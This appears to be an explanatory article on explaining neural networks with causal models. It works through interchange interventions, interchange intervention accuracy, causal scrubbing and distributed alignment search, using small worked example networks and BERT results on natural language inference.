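# Explaining neural networks with causal models: aligning parts of a network with a causal graph, and summarising the network as a Bayesian causal model

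## Two ways to explain a trained network with a causal model

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right often enough. Nobody decides in advance what a given unit will compute, so someone can have every weight of a trained network and still be unable to explain how it gets from input to output. Interpretability is the field that works on this problem.

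Some interpretability methods explain a network with a causal model, a small diagram of variables (for instance "the image contains a head") with arrows showing which variables determine which others. A researcher can draw the diagram first and then look for parts of the network that behave like its nodes, or extract variables from the network's activations and fit a diagram to them. With either approach, it is hard to tell whether the diagram describes what happens inside the network or just reproduces its answers.

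### Causal graphs, rules and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly determine which. The variables with arrows into a node are that node's parents. For example, frost ($F$) makes a road slippery ($S$). A gritting lorry ($G$) goes out when there is frost, and grit makes a frosty road less slippery. The causal graph for this example has the arrows $F \to G$, $F \to S$ and $G \to S$.

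A structural causal model adds to the graph a rule for computing each variable from its parents, plus any outside conditions that the model takes as given, called exogenous variables. Suppose frost comes on one night in five. The council grits the road when the forecast predicts frost, and the forecast is wrong one night in ten, whatever the weather. The model represents damp, wind and traffic together as a random number between 0 and 1, and the road is slippery when that number falls below a threshold: 0.8 for frost without grit, 0.3 for frost with grit, and 0.05 for no frost. Once the outside conditions have values, the rules determine every other variable, including whether the road is slippery.

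A Bayesian causal model, also known as a causal Bayesian network, keeps the graph and folds the outside conditions into probability tables. The table for $G$ has a 0.9 chance of gritting given frost and 0.1 given none. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, use models of this type to explain image classifiers, and take the defining formula from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

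$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid pa_i)$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $x_i$. In words, the probability of a whole night is the product of one table entry per variable.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the structural model this means replacing the variable's rule with a constant. In the graph it means deleting the arrows into that variable. In the formula it means dropping one factor:

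$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid do(x_i')) = \prod_{j \neq i} P(x_j \mid pa_j)$$

for every combination in which $x_i$ has the chosen value $x_i'$, and zero for the rest.

Dropping that factor changes the answers a lot. With the numbers above, the road is slippery on 10% of nights if the council grits every night whatever the forecast, and on 20% if it never grits, so gritting halves the risk. Observation alone would suggest that grit is dangerous, because the road is slippery on about 22% of the nights when someone has gritted it and on about 7% of the nights when nobody has. Gritted nights have the higher figure because they are mostly frosty.

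With the structural model, we can also work out whether the road would have been slippery on a particular night, such as last Tuesday, without the grit. The model represents outside conditions separately, so we can rerun its rules with Tuesday's conditions but no grit. Probability tables average over those conditions, so we generally can't work this out from them.

### A trained network already is a causal model

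Here is a network small enough to write out in full. Its inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It has two hidden values, meaning values between input and output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad h_2 = c$$

ReLU is a standard function in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. So $h_1$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the logical "$a$ and $b$". The output is 1 when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 0.5. The network therefore computes "($a$ and $b$) or $c$".

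This network is already a structural causal model. The inputs are the outside conditions, the hidden values and the output are the variables, and the weights determine the rules. Interventions work as they did in the road example. With $a = b = c = 0$ the output is 0, and holding $h_1$ at 1 on the same input changes the output to 1.

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) proves that every feedforward network (one whose signals run only from input towards output) has a corresponding structural causal model, with the network's units as variables. The same is true of networks with loops once they are unrolled in time. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also treats the transformer, the design behind current language models, as a structural causal model. These models are unusually clean because the inside of the network adds no randomness. A fixed input and a fixed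 intervention allow only one possible set of activations, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can measure and change every low-level variable in a network exactly, and that in an obvious sense they already know all of its low-level causal facts. People studying the weather or a brain don't have this advantage. Stanford AI Lab describes the situation as something of a paradox, since the network remains unexplained even though its causes are fully known.

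A causal model over single neurons lacks the concepts people use when they ask for an explanation. Harradon and colleagues grant that such a model is technically correct but reject it as an explanation. Some neuron may have caused a network to report a pedestrian, but a person wants to know whether the head in the image mattered, and the model has no variable for heads. More experiments on single neurons won't add one. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), intervening on a neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream of it, which the experimenter already knew from the network's wiring diagram.

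Even a small network can be hard to understand from its weights. Geiger and colleagues describe a toy task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious method is to compare the shapes within each pair and then compare the two results. When they train a small network on this task, its weights don't show whether it uses that method.

Part of the reason is that a single unit may be the wrong piece to look at, and a second version of the small network shows how. In version A the two hidden units hold $h_1$ and $h_2$. In version B a fixed linear step mixes the two numbers, and the units hold

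$$u_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. The output now depends on $u_1$ alone and is 1 when $u_1$ exceeds $0.5/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.35. This is the same condition as before, so the two versions give the same output for every input.

| $a$ and $b$ | $c$ | Share of inputs | Version A: $h_1, h_2$ | Version B: $u_1, u_2$ | Output |
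|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | 0 | 3/8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| false | 1 | 3/8 | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1 |
| true | 0 | 1/8 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1 |
| true | 1 | 1/8 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 1 |

In version B, no single unit carries "$a$ and $b$" as one does in version A. For example, $u_1$ is 0.71 both when "$a$ and $b$" is true and $c$ is 0, and when "$a$ and $b$" is false and $c$ is 1. The information is still present along a direction that combines both units, since $h_1 = (u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Real networks are probably more like version B, and researchers have known for decades that single units often help represent several concepts.

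Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that the units inside the network can be removed by substituting the rules into one another, which leaves a model with arrows directly from inputs to outputs. This model is also correct, and it suits their purpose of measuring how much each input affects the output, but it omits the inside of the network. A useful explanation has to include more detail than this model and less than the full wiring diagram.

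### Starting from a hypothesis, or starting from the network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an explanation in that middle position as a surrogate, meaning a simpler model used in place of the network to answer a chosen set of causal questions. A researcher must specify which questions the surrogate should answer, what form it may take (such as a causal graph or a piece of the network), and how to measure its errors. Both procedures in this field produce surrogates, but they differ in where the surrogate comes from.

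In the hypothesis-first approach, a researcher writes down the causal graph. For the small network, the graph has one intermediate variable, $V$ = "$a$ and $b$", and its output is "$V$ or $c$". The researcher then proposes an alignment, which assigns each node to a part of the network, such as a set of units or a direction in the space of activations. (This is unrelated to aligning an AI's values.) To test this, the researcher intervenes on both the graph and the network, usually by overwriting a part of the network with the value it takes on some other input, and checks that the graph predicts the result. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if both respond in the same way to all matching interventions.

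Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers correctly. The network might add the first two, hold the third aside, and then combine them, or it might do something else. Its correct sums aren't enough to tell which. A hypothesis about the algorithm gives the experimenter something definite to look for, but someone has to think of it first. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this strategy "what-then-where" and note that no systematic method exists for choosing which candidate algorithms to try.

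The network-first route begins with the trained network and no graph. The researcher extracts concept variables, which are meant to stand for something a person recognises, from the activations or the inputs. The next step is to fit a causal summary, a smaller causal model that researchers can query instead of the network. Harradon and colleagues did this for image classifiers by compressing the activations into a few concepts and fitting a Bayesian causal model to them. This route doesn't require guessing the algorithm, but the researcher has to hope that the extracted variables mean something and that the fitted arrows match how the network uses them.

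The nearest counterpart to a causal summary in the scheme of Méloux and colleagues is "where-then-what", which first finds a sub-network that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts. However, a causal summary is a new model rather than part of the original network, and it can go wrong in ways that a sub-network can't.

### What a faithful explanation is

Both approaches need a standard of success, and agreement with the network's outputs is too weak, because a causal graph can predict every output correctly and still misdescribe how the network computes it. For the small network, one such rival graph has two intermediate variables, $W_1$ = "$a$ or $c$" and $W_2$ = "$b$ or $c$", and the output "$W_1$ and $W_2$". This output is logically equivalent to "($a$ and $b$) or $c$", so the rival graph is correct on all eight inputs. But the hidden layer doesn't encode $W_1$. Both hidden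 values are 0 when $a = b = c = 0$ and also when $a = 1$ and $b = c = 0$, though $W_1$ is false in the first case and true in the second. $W_1$ therefore can't be recovered from the hidden units in either version A or version B.

A faithful explanation describes the computation the network actually uses, as well as predicting its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its reasons, but highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the predictions and would do better at their work, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the system made its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human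 judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. To show how a convincing but unfaithful explanation can do harm, they give the example of a judge who relies on one for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Researchers in the field use "faithful" more loosely than this. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input, and the explanation counts as faithful if the model's outputs are similar to the network's for nearby inputs. Geiger and colleagues object that such a model has no connection to the network's internal causes. By design, LIME treats versions A and B alike.

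Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the network leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can always find inputs on which the explanation doesn't match the network, and they ask for graded measures instead of a yes or no. For Geiger and colleagues, an experimenter who wants such a measure has to choose how to compare a state of the network with a state of the simple model, which interventions to try and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless these choices are stated.

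It is unsettled whether any such score measures the right thing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess faithfulness with proxy measures, whose results can vary across tasks and models. It calls validating faithfulness an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers can inspect every activation, but each is just a number, and the claim that a group of these numbers plays the role of "$a$ and $b$" is an interpretation that needs its own evidence.

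"Faithfulness" has a different meaning in causal discovery, which recovers a causal graph from data. The faithfulness assumption there is that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow in the graph. The winter road would violate this assumption if frosty roads were never slippery after gritting and slippery half the time without it, with the other numbers unchanged. The road would then be slippery on 5% of frosty nights and 5% of frost-free ones. Frost and slipperiness would look unrelated even though frost causes slipperiness, because gritting would cancel out the effect on average. The faithfulness assumption rules out such coincidences. It concerns the match between a data set and the graph that generated it, so it can hold for concept variables that the network never uses.

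## Stating a causal hypothesis and testing it by swapping activations

A researcher who suspects that the small network computes "$a$ and $b$" on the way to its answer can change that value inside the network and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this test into a step-by-step procedure.

### One swap, step by step

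In version A of the small network, the natural alignment puts the graph's variable $V$ = "$a$ and $b$" at $h_1$. To test this alignment, the researcher sets $V$ in the graph and makes the matching change in the network. Setting $V$ to true in the graph is easy, but in a real network nobody knows in advance which activations represent "true". The researcher therefore copies them from the network's run on another input. This source input supplies the value, and the intervention takes place on the base input.

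Suppose the base is $a = b = c = 0$ and the source is $a = b = 1$, $c = 0$.

1. Run the graph on the source. $V$ is true.
2. Run the graph on the base while holding $V$ at true. The rule "$V$ or $c$" gives 1, which is the graph's prediction.
3. Run the network on the source and record $h_1$, which is 1.
4. Run the network on the base while holding $h_1$ at 1. The other unit keeps its base value of 0, the sum is 1, and the output is 1.

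The outputs match, so this pair of inputs counts as a success. This procedure is called an interchange intervention. Many researchers call it activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2025) proposes treating the two names as synonyms. Others use "activation patching" more broadly, to include setting activations to zero or to their average. A swapped value has an advantage over zero or an average because the network produces it on some input and the graph gives it a definite meaning.

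The correct result of a swap is often different from the output on either input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the causal graph adds the first two and then the third. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the normal outputs are 6 and 15. Replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network added the numbers in some other way, swapping the units that supposedly hold the intermediate sum would be unlikely to produce 12.

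An older way to locate information in a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a variable from the activations. Geiger and colleagues use another small adding network to show why this is weaker evidence than swapping activations. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and a third holds the total. The output copies the total and ignores the other two units. A probe would find the sum of the first two numbers perfectly encoded in the first unit, but overwriting that unit does not change the output.

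Attribution methods measure how much each unit causally contributes to the output, but not what information the unit carries. Suppose a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2, with one unit holding 3 + 4 and another holding 5 + 2. Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, gives both units a score of 7. Swapping activations distinguishes them, because the value swapped into the first unit depends on the first two numbers of the source input, while the value swapped into the second depends on the last two.

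### What a perfect match requires

A single successful test could be luck, so the strict standard, constructive abstraction, requires the graph and the network to respond alike to every intervention that both can express. Geiger and colleagues define it through an alignment with two parts. The first divides the network's variables into non-overlapping cells, with a cell $\Pi_X$ for each node $X$ of the graph and a leftover cell for variables that match no node. The second is a function $\pi_X$ for each node, which translates the values in $\Pi_X$ into a value of $X$.

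In version A, the cell for $V$ contains $h_1$, and $\pi_V$ maps 0 to false and 1 to true. The graph can also include a variable $C$ that copies $c$, which gives $h_2$ a node and makes the output "$V$ or $C$".

Taken together, the functions $\pi_X$ form a map $\tau$ from complete states of the network to complete states of the graph. They also determine a map $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the graph. This second map covers only interventions that have a counterpart. Setting $h_1$ to 1 has one, while setting it to 0.3 has none, because $\pi_V$ gives no translation for 0.3. Write $N_i$ for the network under intervention $i$, $G_{\omega(i)}$ for the graph under the matching intervention, and $\mathrm{Solve}$ for the values that all variables then take. The graph is a constructive abstraction of the network if

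$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(G_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In words, it makes no difference whether the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result, or translates the intervention first and then runs the graph.

An alignment can simplify a network by ignoring some units, treating a group of units as one variable, or treating different activations as the same value. The graph can therefore have far fewer arrows than the network has connections. In the adding network, every unit in the first hidden layer may receive all three numbers, and the units that hold the sum of the first two may also vary with the third. The graph can still omit the arrow from the third number to that sum if the variation doesn't affect the rest of the computation.

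Researchers usually build the translation $\pi_V$ by running the graph and the network on the same inputs and pairing the activations in the cell with the value of the node, rather than writing it by hand. This fails when two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the node, in which case the graph isn't an abstraction under that alignment. The rival graph for the small network, with $W_1$ = "$a$ or $c$" and $W_2$ = "$b$ or $c$", fails in this way because the hidden layer doesn't encode $W_1$.

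### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks seldom meet the strict standard, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For swaps of a single variable $V$ aligned with a part $L$ of the network, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[N^{L \leftarrow s}(b) = G^{V \leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of base-source pairs, and $N^{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ when $L$ has the value it takes on source $s$. $G^{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the graph's output under the same swap applied to $V$, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. IIA is therefore the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the graph predicts. The general definition allows any probability distribution over interventions, including swaps of several variables at once. If the base and source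 are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the graph give the same output.

The small network has eight inputs, so the researcher can run all 64 base-source pairs. The table gives the number of successes for $V$ in version A under different alignments. The last row is a baseline in which the researcher overwrites nothing and compares the network's ordinary output with the graph's prediction.

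| Part of the network overwritten | All 64 pairs | 12 pairs where the output should change | 52 pairs where it should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 64 | 12 | 52 |
| $h_2$ | 34 | 3 | 31 |
| Both units | 40 | 9 | 31 |
| Nothing | 52 | 0 | 52 |

The correct alignment gets all 64 pairs right. Overwriting nothing gets 52 right, or 81%, which would look respectable in a paper and is much better than the alignment with $h_2$. Aligning with any unit that the network computes but never uses would also get 81%.

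The baseline is this high because most swaps of $V$ shouldn't affect the output. When $c$ is 1 on the base, the output is 1 whatever $V$ is. On the other four bases, the swap changes the output only if the source has a different $V$. That is true of six of the eight sources for the one base where $V$ is true, and of two sources for each of the three bases where $V$ is false. The swap should therefore change the output in 6 + 6 = 12 pairs.

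An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without a do-nothing baseline, and the score on the pairs where the output should change is more informative than the overall score. On those 12 pairs, $h_1$ scores 100%, $h_2$ scores 25% and doing nothing scores zero. The baseline depends on which pairs the researcher chooses. If a network solves its task and a tenth of the chosen swaps should change the output, doing nothing scores 90%.

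The rival graph shows why the score on the remaining pairs still matters. Suppose a researcher aligns $W_1$ with the whole hidden layer. Of the 64 swaps of $W_1$, 16 should change the output, and 15 of those succeed. They succeed because overwriting the whole layer reproduces the source's output, which is usually the predicted one on those 16 pairs. Judging by these pairs alone, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the hidden layer encodes $W_1$. On the other 48 pairs, the swap often changes an output that should have stayed the same, and only 33 succeed. The total is 48 of 64, the same as the do-nothing score for $W_1$. Aligning $W_1$ with either single unit gives 44.

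A perfect score is strong evidence when the graph has a single intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues prove that in this case, success on every pair of inputs makes the graph a constructive abstraction of the network on those inputs. With several variables, the researcher also needs to overwrite more than one at a time, each from its own source, so the number of experiments grows quickly. The task with two pairs of shapes has four positions and three possible shapes, so there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 with two sources. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a network for this task by hand so that it first compares the shapes within each pair, and confirmed that it matches the graph on all of these swaps.

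### The first large application

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the method to a 2020 study of how language models handle negation and related word meanings. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied it to a much harder problem in natural language inference, a task in which a network classifies whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The sentences in their data set come from a template with quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some", "no"), adjectives, nouns, adverbs, verbs and negation. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

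The data set came with a causal graph. An algorithm labels each pair of sentences by comparing matching words, combining the results into relations between phrases, and continuing up a tree until it reaches the relation between the two sentences. One intermediate variable is the relation between the two object noun phrases, which records whether the first phrase is narrower than the second, broader, equivalent or unrelated. The researchers asked whether a trained network computes the same variables.

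They trained BERT, a transformer that had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, and an LSTM, an older design that processes a sentence word by word. The LSTM had no earlier training. On the hardest version of the test, where the training examples contain just enough information to work out the rest, BERT was right 88.5% of the time and the LSTM 46.3%. A plausible explanation was that BERT had learned something like the tree.

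The researchers tested the tree one intermediate node at a time, using a separate graph for each in which that node was the only intermediate variable and everything else fed directly into the output. They report results for 13 such graphs. In a simplified example for one of them, the base input has the premise "some happy baker" and the hypothesis "no baker", which contradict each other because the premise's noun phrase is narrower than the hypothesis's. The source input has the premise "every happy person" and the hypothesis "some happy baker". Here the premise's noun phrase is broader, and the correct label is entailment. Putting the source's relation into the base should yield "neutral", a label neither input has on its own, since "some" of a broad group and "none" of a narrower one can both be true.

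Any location in BERT could in principle hold a given variable, but testing them all would have taken too long, so the researchers looked only at the activations above the words the variable concerns and above a few special markers, layer by layer. That left dozens of candidate locations for each variable. They sampled 1,000 examples the network had labelled correctly and ran all million ordered pairs at each location. The experiments took a little over an hour on average for each combination of variable and layer.

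Their measure of success was stricter than IIA. They linked two examples if the swap between them succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest clique, a set of examples all linked to one another. Within a clique, the graph is an exact abstraction of the network. They also required at least one swap in the clique to change the output, because otherwise the variable might make no difference in any of the clique's examples. The table shows the largest clique at any location, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples, for some of the 13 variables.

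| Relation between the two sentences' … | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 0.7 | 38.3 |
| Negations | 0.7 | 21.4 |
| Object adjectives | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| Subject quantifiers | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| Verb phrases | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Subject adjectives | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Subject nouns | 1.2 | 5.5 |

The best result was for the relation between the object noun phrases. The researchers found a set of 383 examples on which BERT uses this relation as the graph predicts, and they located it in the fourth layer above the premise's object adjective. The LSTM never exceeded 2.5% for any variable. Using probes, the researchers found information about the noun phrases at nearly every location they tried, but swaps showed that only a few of those locations affect the output as the graph predicts.

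These numbers support the researchers' claim of a partial match between BERT and the tree, but the evidence for the precise graph is weaker. The researchers compared the graph for the object noun phrases, which combines four words, with neighbouring graphs that add one word or leave out one or two. All the neighbours did worse, many of them much worse, but the one that added the premise's subject noun reached 37.2%, only 11 examples out of 1,000 behind the four-word graph. There is little reason to prefer one of these two graphs over the other on so small a difference.

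The clique measure also selects its examples after the swaps have been run, so it can make a wrong alignment look better than it is. In version A, aligning $V$ with $h_2$ is wrong, but it still produces a clique of four of the eight inputs, including a swap that should change the output. $V$ and $c$ agree on these four inputs, so $h_2$ can stand in for $V$. Such coincidences are much easier to find among eight inputs than among 1,000 varied sentences, and the LSTM's tiny cliques suggest that they didn't inflate the results much. Still, a clique of 38% doesn't show what BERT does with the other 62% of examples. Results for different variables also can't be combined into evidence for the whole tree, because each variable has its own location and its own set of examples.

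Geiger and colleagues trained both networks on complete sentences and on pairs of matching phrases labelled with the correct relation. The phrase pairs trained the networks to compute the same variables that the researchers later looked for inside them. When the researchers left the phrases out, BERT's test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. The LSTM also trained on the phrases but showed little sign of the variables, so this training didn't guarantee the result. Still, the study doesn't show that a network would develop this structure from whole sentences alone.

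### Causal scrubbing

IIA depends on swaps that the researcher has to choose separately from the hypothesis. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a test in which the hypothesis determines the swaps. An explanation of a network implies which activations can change without affecting the network's behaviour. If $h_1$ matters only because it carries $V$, then replacing it with its value on any other input that has the same $V$ should not change the output. If a part of the network is irrelevant according to the explanation, the researcher should be able to replace it with its value on any input without changing the output. The researcher makes all these replacements together, using randomly chosen inputs, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

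In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as a way to test a hypothesis about what information is in every part of a model and how the model combines it. Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of a small language model that performs induction (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text) and a small model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced.

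For version A, with $V$ at $h_1$ and $C$ at $h_2$, the researcher takes $h_1$ from a random input with the same $V$ as the base and $h_2$ from another random input with the same $c$. Neither value changes, so the network's output always stays the same. With the alignment reversed, so that $V$ is at $h_2$ and $C$ is at $h_1$, the output after scrubbing is 1 with probability 5/8 whatever the base input. It matches the original output 53% of the time, which is clear evidence against the reversed alignment.

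The measure of agreement matters here too. The original network outputs 1 on five of its eight inputs, so its average output is also 5/8. A researcher who compared only the average output before and after scrubbing would see no difference and accept the reversed alignment, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Comparing the outputs for each input would reveal these errors.

Causal scrubbing and IIA can disagree even when a researcher applies both correctly. Causal scrubbing never changes the value of a variable in the graph, so it can't detect an explanation that attributes too much information to the network. For example, a graph might have two intermediate nodes that each carry the complete input $(a, b, c)$, one aligned with $h_1$ and the other with $h_2$. Only the base itself matches the base on all three bits, so scrubbing changes nothing and the graph gets a perfect score. If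 the graph reads its output from the first node, swapping that node should give the source's output, but overwriting $h_1$ in the network does so on only 40 of 64 pairs.

Ordinary swaps have the opposite weakness, because everything outside the overwritten part keeps running on the base input. Suppose a network stores three copies of an input bit $x$ in three units and outputs the majority value. A researcher proposes a graph in which these units have no effect on the output, which gets $x$ by another route. Overwriting one copy at a time never changes the output, because the other two still form a majority, so the graph passes every such test. Overwriting two copies together would reveal the mistake. Causal scrubbing reveals it immediately by filling all three units from random inputs, after which the output is right only half the time.

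Causal scrubbing can also test more detailed explanations than a plain swap can. When a unit influences the output by two routes, the researcher can give each route the unit's activation from a different input to check what the unit contributes to each. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so the full test can take a lot of computation.

Both methods compare only outputs, so a graph can pass either test even if it contains a node that affects nothing. Someone could add "$a$ or $b$" to the graph of the small network, with no arrow to the output, and align it with a unit that the network ignores. All 64 swaps would succeed. The researcher can catch this by counting the pairs where the output should change, since there are none. Other wrong explanations can pass even with such checks, particularly when the researcher has much freedom to choose the alignment.

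A failed test is also ambiguous, because either the graph or the alignment may be wrong. Stanford AI Lab regards this as a clear limitation, since a researcher who tests the wrong alignments may miss a causal structure that the network has. For example, version B spreads "$a$ and $b$" across both hidden units. A researcher who overwrote one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use "$a$ and $b$". To find it, they would have to look for a direction in activation space.

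## Searching the network for the parts that carry a causal variable

The table gives the scores for $V$ = "$a$ and $b$" in version B of the small network, on the same 64 base-source pairs as before.

| Part of version B overwritten | All 64 pairs | 12 pairs where the output should change | 52 pairs where it should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 40 | 9 | 31 |
| $u_2$ | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Both units | 40 | 9 | 31 |
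| The direction $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 64 | 12 | 52 |

The output depends only on $u_1$, so overwriting $u_1$ always gives the source's output, just as overwriting both units does. Overwriting $u_2$ has no effect, so its score equals the baseline with no intervention. A researcher who ranked the units by overall IIA would choose $u_2$, even though the output doesn't depend on it.

Suppose the base is $a = b = 1$, $c = 0$, with hidden values (0.71, 0.71), and the source is $a = b = 0$, $c = 1$, with hidden values (0.71, −0.71). In the graph, setting $V$ to its source value, "false", and keeping $c = 0$ from the base gives an output of 0. In the network, overwriting $u_1$, $u_2$ or both leaves the output at 1. The researcher can instead turn the axes back by 45 degrees, which recovers the old $h_1$ and $h_2$ as $y_1 = (u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $y_2 = (u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. In these coordinates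 the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Overwriting $y_1$ alone gives (0, 0), so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also 0, and the output is 0 as the graph predicts.

The function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates is the alignment map. When it is a rotation, the whole swap fits in one formula. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be a layer's activations on the base and the source, and let the columns of $W$ be the directions assigned to $V$, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The activations after the swap are

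$$h = h_b + W W^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

The researcher takes the difference between source and base, keeps the part along the chosen directions, and adds that part to the base. In version B, $W$ has one column, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$.

### Learning the rotation

We know the angle in version B because we built it. In a trained network, we have to search for the directions, and there are infinitely many to try. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds them by gradient descent, the same step-by-step method used to train networks.

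1. Choose a site in the network, such as one layer, and decide how many rotated dimensions each variable gets.
2. Freeze the network and the graph, so that only the rotation can change.
3. Draw random bases and sources, and run the graph to get the output that each swap should produce.
4. Start from an arbitrary rotation of the site's activations. Assign the first few rotated coordinates to the first variable and the next few to the second. Leave the rest unassigned, so that they always keep their base values.
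5. Carry out the swaps in the network, measure how far its outputs are from the graph's, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference. Repeat this many times.
6. Compute IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

For a single variable, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\left(N^{W \leftarrow s}(b),\; G^{V \leftarrow s}(b)\right)$$

where $N^{W \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base after the swap along $W$, and $G^{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the graph's. CE is cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the graph's answer. It is small when the network confidently agrees with the graph.

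DAS uses this loss instead of IIA because IIA counts successes, and that count stays the same when the rotation changes slightly, so it gives gradient descent no gradient to use. In version B, any direction within 15 degrees of the correct one scores 64 out of 64, so a perfect IIA can leave the direction quite uncertain.

### Two tests with small graphs

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the task with two pairs of shapes. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 units until they were always right, including on new inputs. They compared three graphs that all solve the task. The first has two intermediate variables, one for whether the left pair matches and one for whether the right pair matches. The second has only the variable for the left pair, and the third has only a variable for the identity of the first shape.

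The graph with both comparisons reached an IIA of 97% in the first hidden layer of the 16-unit network when each variable had two rotated dimensions, and 100% when each had eight, so that the two variables together filled the layer. In later layers, IIA never exceeded 67%. A brute-force search over groups of neighbouring units reached 60%, and the single-unit alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. The graph with the identity of the first shape stayed near the chance level of 50%.

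A group of dimensions that seems to hold "the left pair matches" might instead record the two shapes, leaving later layers to work out whether they match. To check this, the researchers froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the dimensions for the left comparison, looking for the identity of the first shape. They again got about 50%. The network seems to keep the result of the comparison in those dimensions and discard the shapes.

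The same check had a different outcome for natural language inference. The researchers used sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" in the premise and "car" in the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if the premise has the narrower word, but a negation in the sentences reverses the answer. The graph therefore has one variable for the relation between the two words and another for negation. The network was BERT, fine-tuned until it made no mistakes on the task. The researchers searched only the activations of a special marker, which BERT uses for its final classification.

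IIA was 100% in layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. In layer 7 it was at most 67%. The nearest alignment with single units got 51%. But when the researchers searched inside the dimensions aligned with the relation between the words, they found the identity of a single word with an IIA of 97% or 98%. They concluded that these dimensions store two word identities side by side rather than the relation itself, even though the graph correctly predicts the effects of swaps.

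These scores are the best of three training runs, measured on the pairs used to fit the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated. Geiger and colleagues also tracked the scores on held-out pairs. Fitting the rotation took 502 seconds for the shapes and 1,105 for the sentences. Their brute-force search took 31 seconds for the shapes, but it tried only 32 groups of units. They estimate that testing every group of 16 units out of 32 would take $6 \times 10^8$ seconds, or about 19 years.

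### Learning how many dimensions to swap

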